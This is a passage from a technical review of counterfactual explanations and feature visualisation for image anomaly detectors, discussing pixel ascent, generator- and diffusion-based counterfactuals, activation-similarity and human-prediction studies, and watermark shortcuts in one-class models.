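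They also multiply each pixel's gradient by its squared reconstruction error. Pixels that the autoencoder already reproduces well then hardly change, and the search needs fewer steps. In their experiments, the search stopped once the reconstruction error was lower than that of any training image, so the model rates the final image as more normal than everything it was trained on.

Dehaene and colleagues compared each faulty image with its optimised version and checked whether the differences fell on the defect. They measured this with a pixel-level AUROC, which shows how well the differences separate defective pixels from intact ones. They tested four autoencoders on 15 product categories, using each autoencoder's ordinary reconstruction as the baseline. The optimised images did worse than the baseline in only five of the 60 comparisons, and the average relative improvement was 9.52% (median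 4.33%).

Optimising the image over many steps also located defects better than using a single gradient as the defect map. For a variational autoencoder trained on images of metal grids, the single gradient scored 63.5% and the full optimisation 96.1%.

These figures show that the changes were in the right place, but not that the results looked like flawless products. The task also suits the penalty, because a scratch covers few pixels and the rest of the image should stay unchanged. Turning a zero into a three, by contrast, takes the kind of large change that the penalty discourages. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies the same approach to time series, with a similar objective and an extra step that selects which features to explain.

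### Training a generator to make the changes

Liznerski and colleagues did attempt to turn one kind of object into another. Instead of optimising each image separately, they trained a generator, a network that takes an anomaly and outputs a changed version in one pass. Its training combines several losses:

- The detector should give the output a requested anomaly score, which is 0 for a counterfactual.
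- A second network, the discriminator, should be unable to tell the output from a real image.
- If the requested score is the one the input already has, the generator should return the input unchanged.
- Running the generator again on its output, with the original score requested, should restore the original image.
- A third network should be able to tell which of two "concepts" the generator used, so that each anomaly gets two distinct counterfactuals.

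In free pixel ascent, only the detector's gradient guides the changes to the image. Here the detector supplies one of five training signals, and the discriminator learns from real images what the output should look like. If a three appears, its shape could come from the detector or the discriminator.

They tested three detectors. The first is an ordinary classifier with outlier exposure, which means it also trains on a large set of unrelated images as stand-in anomalies (handwritten letters for MNIST, and photographs of other objects for CIFAR-10). The second, hypersphere classification, also uses outlier exposure, but it pulls normal images towards a centre in feature space and pushes the stand-ins away. The third, Deep SVDD, uses no stand-in anomalies.

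They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using features extracted by a network trained on photographs. They divided the counterfactuals' FID from real normal images by the unaltered anomalies' FID from the same images. At 100%, the counterfactuals are as far from the normal class as the anomalies were, and 0% would be a perfect match. The table gives averages over all ten choices of a single normal class.

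| Dataset | Detector | AUROC, unaltered anomalies | AUROC, counterfactuals | AUROC after retraining on counterfactuals | Normalised FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Classifier | 97.7% | 72.0% | 91.3% | 43% |
| MNIST | Hypersphere | 97.6% | 80.8% | 85.6% | 68% |
| MNIST | Deep SVDD | 78.8% | 75.2% | 46.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classifier | 96.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% | 116% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hypersphere | 95.9% | 49.9% | 54.8% | 300% |
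| CIFAR-10 | Deep SVDD | 55.4% | 54.6% | 50.8% | 116% |

For both detectors with outlier exposure, the scores of counterfactual photographs reached the level of real normal images, but the pictures ended up further from the normal class than the anomalies had been. With hypersphere classification, they were three times as far away. On digits, the scores moved only part of the way to the normal level, but the pictures came closer to real normal ones. Liznerski and colleagues suggest that a given digit can be redrawn as a normal one in only a few ways, so requiring two distinct counterfactuals forces the generator to produce unusual variants.

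With cats as the normal class, the classifier's counterfactuals scored as more normal than real cats in about 70% of pairs. Their normalised FID was 137%, which means they were less like cats than the anomalies were. This is similar to the huge bold three in the invented example.

An AUROC near 50% means little if the detector was already weak. Deep SVDD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 54.6% with the altered images, but it was already 55.4% with the unaltered anomalies. On MNIST it fell by only 3.6 points, and the FID of 100% fits Liznerski and colleagues' observation that the generator often reproduced the anomaly. Their version of Deep SVDD gave normal and anomalous digits average scores only about 0.01 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so training the generator towards a score of 0 put almost no pressure on it to change the image.

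A second reason may be that the generator for Deep SVDD had no real examples of anomalies to train on, because Liznerski and colleagues used the stand-in anomalies to train the generator as well as the detector. Their Deep SVDD was also unusually weak. With threes as the normal class, it reached 72%, whereas Ruff and colleagues reported 91.9%. A better-trained version might give better counterfactuals.

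### Can the counterfactuals replace real normal images?

The retraining column comes from a stricter test. Liznerski and colleagues trained a new detector on counterfactuals instead of real normal images, then tested it on real images. If the counterfactuals really resembled the normal class, the new detector should recognise that class.

For the digit classifier, the result was 91.3%, not far below the 97.7% from real training images. With threes as the normal class, it was 94%, and the normalised FID was 33%. These figures are the closest to a measurement of the zero-to-three experiment, but they average over all nine other digits and come from a different detector and a trained generator.

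On photographs, the retrained detectors reached only 59.0% and 54.8%. The original detectors had ranked these counterfactuals about equal to real normal images, but the counterfactuals evidently lacked much of the information needed to train a new detector on the class.

Liznerski and colleagues compare these figures with chance (50%), but a detector trained on unchanged anomalies could do worse than chance, because it would learn to treat the anomalies as normal. Deep SVDD's results on MNIST fit this. After retraining, its AUROC was between 34% and 46% for nine of the ten digits, and the digit one, at 76%, raised the average to 46.2%. Retraining each detector on the unaltered anomalies would provide a useful extra baseline for measuring how much the counterfactuals improve on them.

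### A bias that the counterfactuals exposed

Liznerski and colleagues made a coloured version of MNIST in which the normal class contained all red digits and ones of any colour. A green seven was therefore an anomaly, and either turning it red or turning it into a one would make it normal. The counterfactuals for the classifier with outlier exposure did both, and the classifier's AUROC was 98%.

They then trained a second classifier with only blue anomalies as examples of what to reject. Its AUROC on anomalies of all colours fell to 75%. The generator still produced roughly sensible counterfactuals for a blue zero, but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight. They concluded that the classifier was biased towards treating blue as anomalous and had failed to generalise to other colours.

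The classifier can't reject images just for being blue, because the normal class included blue images of the digit one. It could separate all the training anomalies from the normal images by rejecting any digit that is blue and not a one, but this rule doesn't cover yellow eights. If the classifier already scores a yellow eight as normal, the generator doesn't need to change the image, and the unchanged image correctly reflects the classifier's behaviour.

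The AUROC had already shown that something was wrong, and the counterfactuals suggested what it was, but they are not conclusive. If the generator was also trained only on blue anomalies, it may simply not have learned to handle other colours. Recolouring a yellow eight blue and scoring it again would test the classifier without the generator. A jump in the anomaly score would confirm that the classifier is biased towards treating blue as anomalous.

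### Repairing defects with a diffusion model

In *AR-Pro*, Ji, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on images of flawless products so that it could redraw the faulty part of a product as it should have looked. A diffusion model turns noise into an image by removing a little noise at each step.

Their method needs a detector whose anomaly score is a sum of scores for individual pixels, plus an optional extra term. Reconstruction error has this form. The program marks the pixels whose scores exceed the 90th percentile in the training data and treats them as the defect. After each denoising step, it adjusts the image to improve four properties:

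- The whole image's anomaly score should be lower than before.
- The area outside the defect should look like the original.
- The score of the marked area should improve.
- The score elsewhere should not get much worse.

It then restores the original image everywhere outside the marked area, with a matching amount of noise. Transformation classifiers and Deep SVDD don't naturally produce scores for individual pixels, so the method doesn't apply to them directly.

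On photographs, Ji and colleagues compared these guided repairs with images from an unguided diffusion model. They counted a repair as normal if its score passed a 95% confidence threshold set from the training data. Every guided repair passed in 25 of 27 product categories, and 96% passed in the other two.

But in 19 of the 27 categories, every unguided image also passed, even though the diffusion model received no information from the detector. A passing score in those categories is therefore little evidence of anything except that the detector accepts realistic products. Guidance made a large difference in some of the others. For metal grids, none of the unguided images passed and all the guided ones did. For sensor recordings, guidance raised the average pass rate from 2.67% to 95.33%.

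On photographs, guided repairs also stayed much closer to the original outside the marked area, typically differing from it by 97% less than unguided repairs. Much of this probably comes from restoring the original image in that area after each step. The unguided model turned one circuit board the other way round, which suggests that it ran without that step. The guided distances are also almost identical across all 12 categories of one dataset, from 8.34 to 8.41, as one would expect if the original were copied with a fixed amount of leftover noise.

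Ji and colleagues also varied the weights of the four properties and found little effect. They take this to mean that the method is robust and needs little tuning. It could also mean that some of the properties contribute little.

### Pixel changes compared with reconstructions

Pohland and Tomlin (2025) made the most direct comparison of pixel-space optimisation with its alternatives in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*. They started from images on which a classifier was likely to be wrong and looked for similar images on which it would be reliable. Their competency score is only partly a normality score, because it multiplies the classifier's confidence by the probability that the image resembles the training data, which they estimate from an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

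The experiments applied several methods to 600 images of speed limit signs and 600 simulated images of the moon, with flaws such as noise, odd brightness or unfamiliar content. Pixel descent changes the image itself and penalises the LPIPS distance from the original. Reconstruction passes the image through the autoencoder without optimisation. Code descent optimises the autoencoder's compressed description of the image. The last method ignores most of the original and returns the reconstruction of the most similar familiar image. FID here is the raw distance from real, familiar images.

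| Method | Signs: success | Signs: FID | Moon: success | Moon: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original images) | 0% | 29.8 | 0% | 10.8 |
| Pixel descent | 98.3% | 83.6 | 80.0% | 12.4 |
| Reconstruction | 74.7% | 8.7 | 88.7% | 2.6 |
| Code descent | 100% | 8.5 | 98.3% | 2.6 |
| Most similar familiar image | 91.3% | 9.2 | 99.5% | 2.5 |

On road signs, pixel descent nearly always raised the score past the threshold while barely changing the image's appearance (an LPIPS distance of 0.01). However, the altered images were almost three times as far from real signs as the originals were. Pohland and Tomlin found that the changes were sometimes hard to see and generally did not address the cause of the low score.

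Reconstruction succeeded 75% of the time on signs and 89% on moon images, without using the score's gradient. The score is somewhat biased towards this method, because an autoencoder can usually reproduce its own output well. The last method's high success rate has a similar explanation, since it works like replacing the zero with a three from the training set.

The closest parallel to turning a zero into a three involved 20 km/h signs, which the classifier had never seen. In one example, the autoencoder-based methods replaced the 2 with a digit from a familiar sign. This shows what a familiar sign looks like, but not whether the 2 caused the classifier's low score.

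Pohland and Tomlin also tested whether counterfactuals help a language model, the 11-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2, explain why the classifier might be unreliable on a given image. For noisy signs, adding a counterfactual raised the share of correct answers from 10% to between 64% and 74%. For the unfamiliar 20 km/h signs, the share was 2% without a counterfactual and 0% or 1% with one. A newer model might well notice the changed digit. They did not include pixel descent in this test, and they did not run a similar test with people.

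### Does a realistic image reflect the detector or the generator?

Altmeyer and colleagues distinguish a counterfactual's plausibility from its faithfulness. It is plausible if it looks like real data from the target class, and faithful if it agrees with what the model has learned about that class. They illustrate the difference by using three methods to turn an MNIST nine into a seven for an ordinary classifier. One result was almost indistinguishable from the nine, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third, made with a generator, looked much more like a seven. The classifier was highly confident that each was a seven, so we can't tell from its confidence which image best represents what it has learned.

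A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from images sampled from the model itself. Each sample starts as random values and is changed repeatedly to raise the class's raw score, with a little noise added at each step. The noise spreads the samples across high-scoring images, instead of letting each settle at the nearest peak in the score.

The same idea could work for a one-class model, with the normality score in place of the class score, but the score would have to be scaled. This kind of sampling draws an image x with probability proportional to e^s(x), where s(x) is its score. Golan and El-Yaniv's simplified score runs from 0 to 1, so the best image would be only about 2.7 times as likely as the worst, and the samples would be close to noise. Multiplying the score by 100 would concentrate the samples on high-scoring images, but the model doesn't determine the right multiplier.

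An optimised image may reflect the model accurately and still look unrealistic. Ernst's search on Deep SVDD ended in noise that the model classified as normal. A clean digit from a generator would look plausible, but the noise would be a better guide to what the model accepts.

Recent methods rely more heavily on generators. *Counter-DECEIVR* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2026) explains deepfake detectors, which are not one-class models, by changing a fake face until the detector classifies it as real. It uses FLUX.1-dev, a large pretrained image generator, with the prompt "A real face". At each guided step, the detector's gradient moves the image's compressed description 5% to 10% as far as the generator does. These percentages aren't the detector's share of the result, because small steps in a consistent direction can add up, but Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute the realism to the generator.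 *FiRe* (2026) describes a similar role for the generator in an older method, ACE, which starts from an adversarial perturbation and uses a diffusion model to make the change more meaningful.

Results obtained with a generator can still provide evidence about the detector. One can keep the generator fixed and run it with no detector, with a detector whose weights are random, and with a second trained detector. Comparing the images separates features that depend on the detector from those that appear in every run, which come from the generator or the starting image.

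Liznerski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results include a partial version of this test. The classifier and hypersphere classification used the same stand-in anomalies and generator design and had almost the same AUROC (96.0% and 95.9%), but their counterfactuals had normalised FIDs of 116% and 300%. The choice of detector clearly affected the pictures, but it may not have done so through learned features. The two detectors also compute their scores with different formulas, and one score may be harder for the generator to optimise.

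## Do optimised images show which features the model uses on real images?

The detector may not use the features in an optimised image when it scores real images, even if all of those features come from the detector rather than a generator. People often assume that it does. For example, if an optimised zero opens on the left, they may conclude that the detector relies on a left opening when it scores handwritten digits.

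### Three claims behind the inference

"Relies on F" can mean at least three things:

- Local sensitivity: adding F to this particular image, or to one very like it, raises the score.
- General effect: adding F to real images usually raises their scores, and removing it usually lowers them.
- Reason for acceptance: the detector accepts normal images because they have F.

Gradient ascent is good evidence of local sensitivity, but it changes many pixels at once. A zero might gain both an opening on its left side and some faint static, and the static might account for most of the rise in the normality score. To check, one can restore the zero's original left side, keep the other changes and score the image again.

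Local sensitivity to a feature doesn't guarantee that the feature has a general effect or explains why the detector accepts a real image. Suppose a detector gives a high score to any digit that opens to the left or has thick strokes, and every three in the training set has both. Opening a thin zero on the left raises its score. Opening a thick zero has no effect because its score is already high, so the general effect depends on how many real digits have thin strokes. Closing the left side of a thick three doesn't lower its score, so the opening can't be the only reason the detector accepts it.

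Ascent can also fail to reveal features that the starting image already has. For example, a zero and a three from MNIST both have a black background. If the detector depends on that background, the ascent probably won't change it, so comparing the images before and after won't show that the detector uses it.

### Do optimised images activate a network as real ones do?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes optimised images the same way as photographs. They used Inception-V1, a classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They made the images with a popular method by Olah and colleagues (2017), which starts from noise and shifts, rotates and rescales the image between optimisation steps. If an optimised image of a cat shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units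 as photographs of cats in each layer.

They chose ten categories at random and made ten optimised images for each. They compared pairs of images by their activations in each layer, using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similar the ranking of the layer's units by activation is for the two images. They then rescaled the result so that 1 is the typical similarity of two photographs from the same category and 0 is that of two photographs from different categories. For example, suppose two cat photographs correlate at 0.50 in some layer, a cat photograph and a pizza photograph at 0.30, and a cat photograph and an optimised cat image at 0.32. The rescaled similarity of the last pair is (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

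Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the rescaled similarity was close to 0, meaning that activations for optimised images of a category were no more similar to those for real images of that category than activations for images of other categories were. Similarity rose in the last third, but some rise is expected there because the pixels were optimised to activate a unit in the last layer. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

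One objection is that a network may process any unusual picture differently. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs, one with new pictures of ImageNet's categories and one with objects from outside them. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same category from these sets were still much more alike than an optimised image and a photograph. This only partly answers the objection, because both photographs in each pair came from the same unusual set. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be closer to comparing optimised images with photographs.

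Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion seems too strong for a test of one network, one method and ten categories. The network's largest layer contains 802,816 values, so an optimised image of a cat could share a few important responses with photographs of cats and still have a low correlation overall. The result does show that a network may process an optimised image differently from a photograph, even when the image is recognisable and produces a high activation.

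An optimised image could also pass the test and still mislead viewers about which feature a unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a dataset where all cows stand on grass. If its optimised image showed realistic cows on grass, the image would pass, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows.

The test would suit a digit detector well. One could scale similarity so that it is typically 1 between two real threes and 0 between a real zero and a real three. An unaltered zero would start at about 0, and any rise would be due to the ascent. If the zero reached a high normality score while its similarity stayed near 0 in the middle layers, it would have reached that score without activating those layers as threes do. The last layer of Deep SVDD would be fairly uninformative, because the score measures closeness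 to the centre in that layer. No one seems to have published this test for a one-class detector.

### What a function's extremes leave undetermined

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what someone could learn from optimised images if the optimisation worked perfectly. Suppose it returned the images with the highest and lowest scores, along with those scores, and the person had to predict a new image's score from these alone.

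An input might be a single number x between 0 and 1, with two possible scoring functions. The first is f(x) = x. The second, g, rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 0.09 at x = 0.9, then climbs steeply to 1 at x = 1.

| Input x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 (maximum) | 1 | 1 |

The two functions agree exactly at the extremes, but at 0.8, f gives 0.8 and g gives 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector using f would accept every input from 0.5 upwards, while one using g would accept only those above about 0.945. Any single guess for the score at 0.8 must be wrong by at least 0.36 for one of the functions.

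The theorem generalises this example. Always guessing halfway between the lowest and highest scores is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee a smaller error, because for any strategy and any function f, there is another function with the same extremes on which the strategy is wrong by at least half the range somewhere. This holds for neural networks, and even for functions that never decrease. The proof constructs two functions with the same extremes. Halfway between the inputs that produce those extremes, one function is still at its minimum while the other has already reached its maximum. No strategy can even guarantee that it will correctly tell whether a new input's score is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

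Knowing a limit on how fast the score can change can help. If the score in the example could never change faster than x, f would be the only possibility, because g rises at a rate of 9.1 near the end. But if an image detector has a known limit of this kind, a high score at the optimised image guarantees high scores only for images close to it.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that trained networks behave like g. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could plausibly produce, but they don't establish how often it does. Softmax saturation can give a probability the shape of such a function.

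In practice, someone who has a detector can also score real images, and scoring a single real example at x = 0.8 would be enough to distinguish f from g. The examples need to cover the whole range of scores, because the theorem also applies when we know only the few highest-scoring inputs.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations almost at will while barely changing its behaviour on real images. They recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them.

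### How much does the path add?

A defender of the digit experiment could reply that ascent from a real image produces a series of images and scores, not just the maximum that the theorem covers. In the one-dimensional example, a path that starts at 0.2 and climbs in small steps passes close to 0.8, so its recorded scores would distinguish f from g.

With images, the path covers far less of the input space. An ascent of 200 steps on an MNIST digit yields 200 scores and 200 gradients of 784 entries each. These are good evidence of the score's local sensitivity, but only along one path from one zero. Most of the images on that path are part zero and part three, unlike anything in the test set, and the path may not pass near any real three.

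Starting from many real images would be more informative than taking more steps from one. If the first few steps began to open the left side of nearly every zero, six and eight in the test set, that would be some evidence that the effect is general. It would still only show the effect of small changes, and opening the left side completely could have a different effect.

Geirhos and colleagues also studied such paths. For each of 84 units in Inception-V1, they started from the 20 photographs that activated it most and took 512 steps of gradient ascent. They measured the angle between successive gradients, which is small when the path is nearly straight, and compared it with how well people could interpret the unit in an earlier study. Units whose paths began straighter tended to be easier to interpret (rank correlation −0.36). Later steps added little, and the path's average distance from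 a straight line had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). They regard this as preliminary. They tested many path lengths, so the reported p-value of 0.001 for the opening steps may overstate the certainty.

### Can people predict a network's responses?

If optimised images show which features matter, they should help people predict how a network will respond to real images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that activated a channel strongly and images that activated it very little. A channel is a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the picture. Participants then chose which of two photographs would activate the channel strongly.

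With optimised images, people chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With real photographs that strongly activated the channel, they scored 92% and were about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. With only one reference image, they scored 65% for an optimised image and 73% for a photograph. Experts did no better than laypeople. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 gave similar results.

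The task was easy because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the range of activations. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task that comes closer to testing a feature's general effect. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered part of each with a plain square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more strongly. The study recruited 323 people online, each of whom saw only one kind of reference image.

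| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs (Borowski and colleagues) | Choosing between two covered copies (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Optimised images | 82% | 67% |
| Real photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

In the harder task, optimised images and real photographs each improved people's predictions by about seven percentage points. The abstract gives 68% accuracy for optimised images. Always picking the copy with the main object uncovered, without any reference images, would have scored 63%. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the optimised images gave people no better causal understanding than simpler alternatives. People scored close to or just above chance on most channels, though a few channels were easy.

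Later studies have tested other networks and better visualisations. *Sparks of Explainability* reports a study with 174 participants on output units of three networks. It compared the method of Olah and colleagues, MACO (the fixed-frequency method of Fel and colleagues), and no visualisation. Both the type of visualisation and the network affected how often people chose correctly. In *VITAL* (2025), 58 participants found the images from a new method easier to understand than those from its competitors. This result matters less here than a prediction test, because an image can be easy to understand without showing what the network responds to. Newer networks do not seem to help either, since *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that larger models, larger datasets, and different designs or training methods did not make individual units easier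 to interpret.

Success in these tasks may also overstate how well people understand a feature. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a trial in which corn appears among the images that barely activate a unit, so a participant can rule out the photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. The paper therefore includes a control that replaces the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. If the task measured only understanding of the feature, accuracy should then fall to 50%.

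None of these studies used a one-class model. A study of a detector trained on threes would need an especially careful design, because people would guess that the more three-like of two digits scores higher, and they would often be right without seeing any optimised images. The informative pairs are those in which the less convincing three scores higher. If optimised images helped people predict these cases, the images would reveal something about the detector that people couldn't infer from its training class alone.

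### One-class models and watermarks

A shortcut is a feature that helps a model in training but has nothing to do with the task. Researchers also speak of a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions.

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2021) reports such an effect with FCDD, a relative of Deep SVDD whose score can be displayed as a heatmap. Its network outputs a small grid of numbers, each depending on only one region of the image. Training pushes these numbers towards zero for normal images and upwards for examples of anomalies, and their sum is the anomaly score. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image gives the heatmap, which shows how much each region adds to the score, but only approximately because the regions overlap.

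On photographs of industrial products, FCDD's heatmaps located defects with an average pixel-level AUROC of 92%, compared with 89% for the pixel optimisation of Dehaene and colleagues. FCDD benefited from a pretrained network and from artificial defects made of coloured blobs.

The watermark experiment used PASCAL VOC, a photo collection in which about a fifth of the horse pictures have a watermark in the lower left corner. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues trained FCDD with horses as the anomalies and ImageNet photographs as the normal class. In some pictures the heatmap was brightest on the watermark instead of the horse. In others it highlighted bars and fences, which are common in pictures of horses jumping.

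This shows that a one-class model can respond strongly to a watermark, but the set-up was unusual because the watermark made images look more anomalous and the detector had been trained on some examples of the anomalies. The evidence is a selection of heatmaps, with no count of how often the effect occurred and no test of how removing the watermark affected the score.

A detector trained only on horses might behave differently, and how would depend on the type of detector. Deep SVDD is trained to map horses with and without a watermark to the same point, so it should learn to ignore the watermark. Training a transformation classifier instead rewards using the watermark, because the direction of the lettering reveals every flip and quarter turn, and its position reveals the shift. If most of the training pictures had the watermark, the classifier could learn to rely on it instead of the horse.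 A picture of a truck with the same watermark might then score as normal. This is an inference from how the two methods work, and it would be easy to test.

Other work suggests that shortcuts are common in anomaly detectors. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared heatmaps with hand-marked defects and found that every model in the study sometimes relied on the wrong parts of the image, though the errors differed between models. Combining the models reduced the problem. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that a shortcut in industrial inspection can cause a detector to miss a wide range of defects.

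### Would pixel ascent expose a watermark?

Optimising an image could reveal that the model relies on a watermark, if the watermark raises the normality score and the starting image doesn't have one. Changes concentrated in one corner would be a useful clue, even if the lettering was unreadable. But optimisation could also miss the watermark for several reasons.

The gradient may be zero where the watermark is absent. Suppose a detector measures how well the corner matches the watermark, as a number m from 0 to 1, and adds max(0, m − 0.5) to the score. Pasting in the whole watermark raises the score by 0.5. In a blank corner, m is 0 and increasing it slightly adds nothing to the score, so gradient ascent does not change the corner.

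A smoothness penalty or a blur could also remove the watermark, since small lettering is fine detail. If the starting image already has the watermark, the ascent may keep it. Lowering the score might then expose the shortcut, because erasing the watermark would be an effective way to make the image less normal. For FCDD's horses the directions are reversed, so raising the normality score of a watermarked horse should tend to erase the watermark.

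### Tests on real images

Pasting the watermark onto real images, or erasing it from them, avoids most of these problems. This measures the effect of the whole feature, including any effect the gradient misses. The same approach works for a left opening. Other tests can help decide which features are worth editing.

| Test | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Undo part of the change to the optimised image | Local sensitivity | Covers one image |
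| Add or remove F in many real images | General effect | The edit may itself look anomalous |
| Remove F from accepted normal images and count the rejections | Reason for acceptance | Another feature may be enough without F |
| Compare activations in each layer | Similar processing of optimised and real images | Doesn't identify F |
| Inspect high-scoring real images | A possible general effect | F may only accompany the feature that matters |
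| Heatmaps | A location worth editing | Don't show which property of that location matters |

To test whether the left opening generally affects the score, one could close the left side of every three in the test set and open the left side of every zero. Each edit needs a control of similar size, such as adding the same amount of ink to the right of the three. If closing the left side lowered the average score by 0.40 and the control lowered it by 0.35, most of the drop would come from adding ink rather than from closing the opening. Controls are especially important for one-class models, because a plain square over part of a photograph is itself an anomaly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* suggests more natural edits, such as changing the background, deleting the main object or combining objects and backgrounds from different categories.

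To test whether the model accepts threes because of the opening on their left side, we can close the opening in accepted threes and count how many then fall below the threshold. If few do, the opening may still matter. The imaginary detector accepted either an opening or thick strokes, so removing just one of these from a thick three would have no effect, but removing both would lead to rejection. Tests on single features can therefore underestimate how much a model uses them.

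Real images that score highly are the easiest source of hypotheses about which features the model uses. If a detector trained on threes accepts anything that opens to the left, many sevens should be among its highest-scoring anomalies. High-scoring sevens would not prove that the detector relies on the left opening, because sevens share other features with threes, but they would show which edits to try. Low-scoring threes are just as useful, because their left opening was evidently not enough for a high score.

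Heatmaps narrow the search to part of the image. For a detector trained on acorns, FCDD's heatmaps tended to mark green and brown areas as normal and other colours as anomalous, but they also marked a green caterpillar as anomalous. This suggests the detector used both colour and shape. Liznerski and colleagues argued in 2024, when they proposed counterfactuals, that a heatmap shows where an anomaly is but not which of its properties matter. A bright patch on a red barn could be due to the barn's colour, straight edges or size. Recolouring the barn green and scoring the image again would show whether the colour made the difference.
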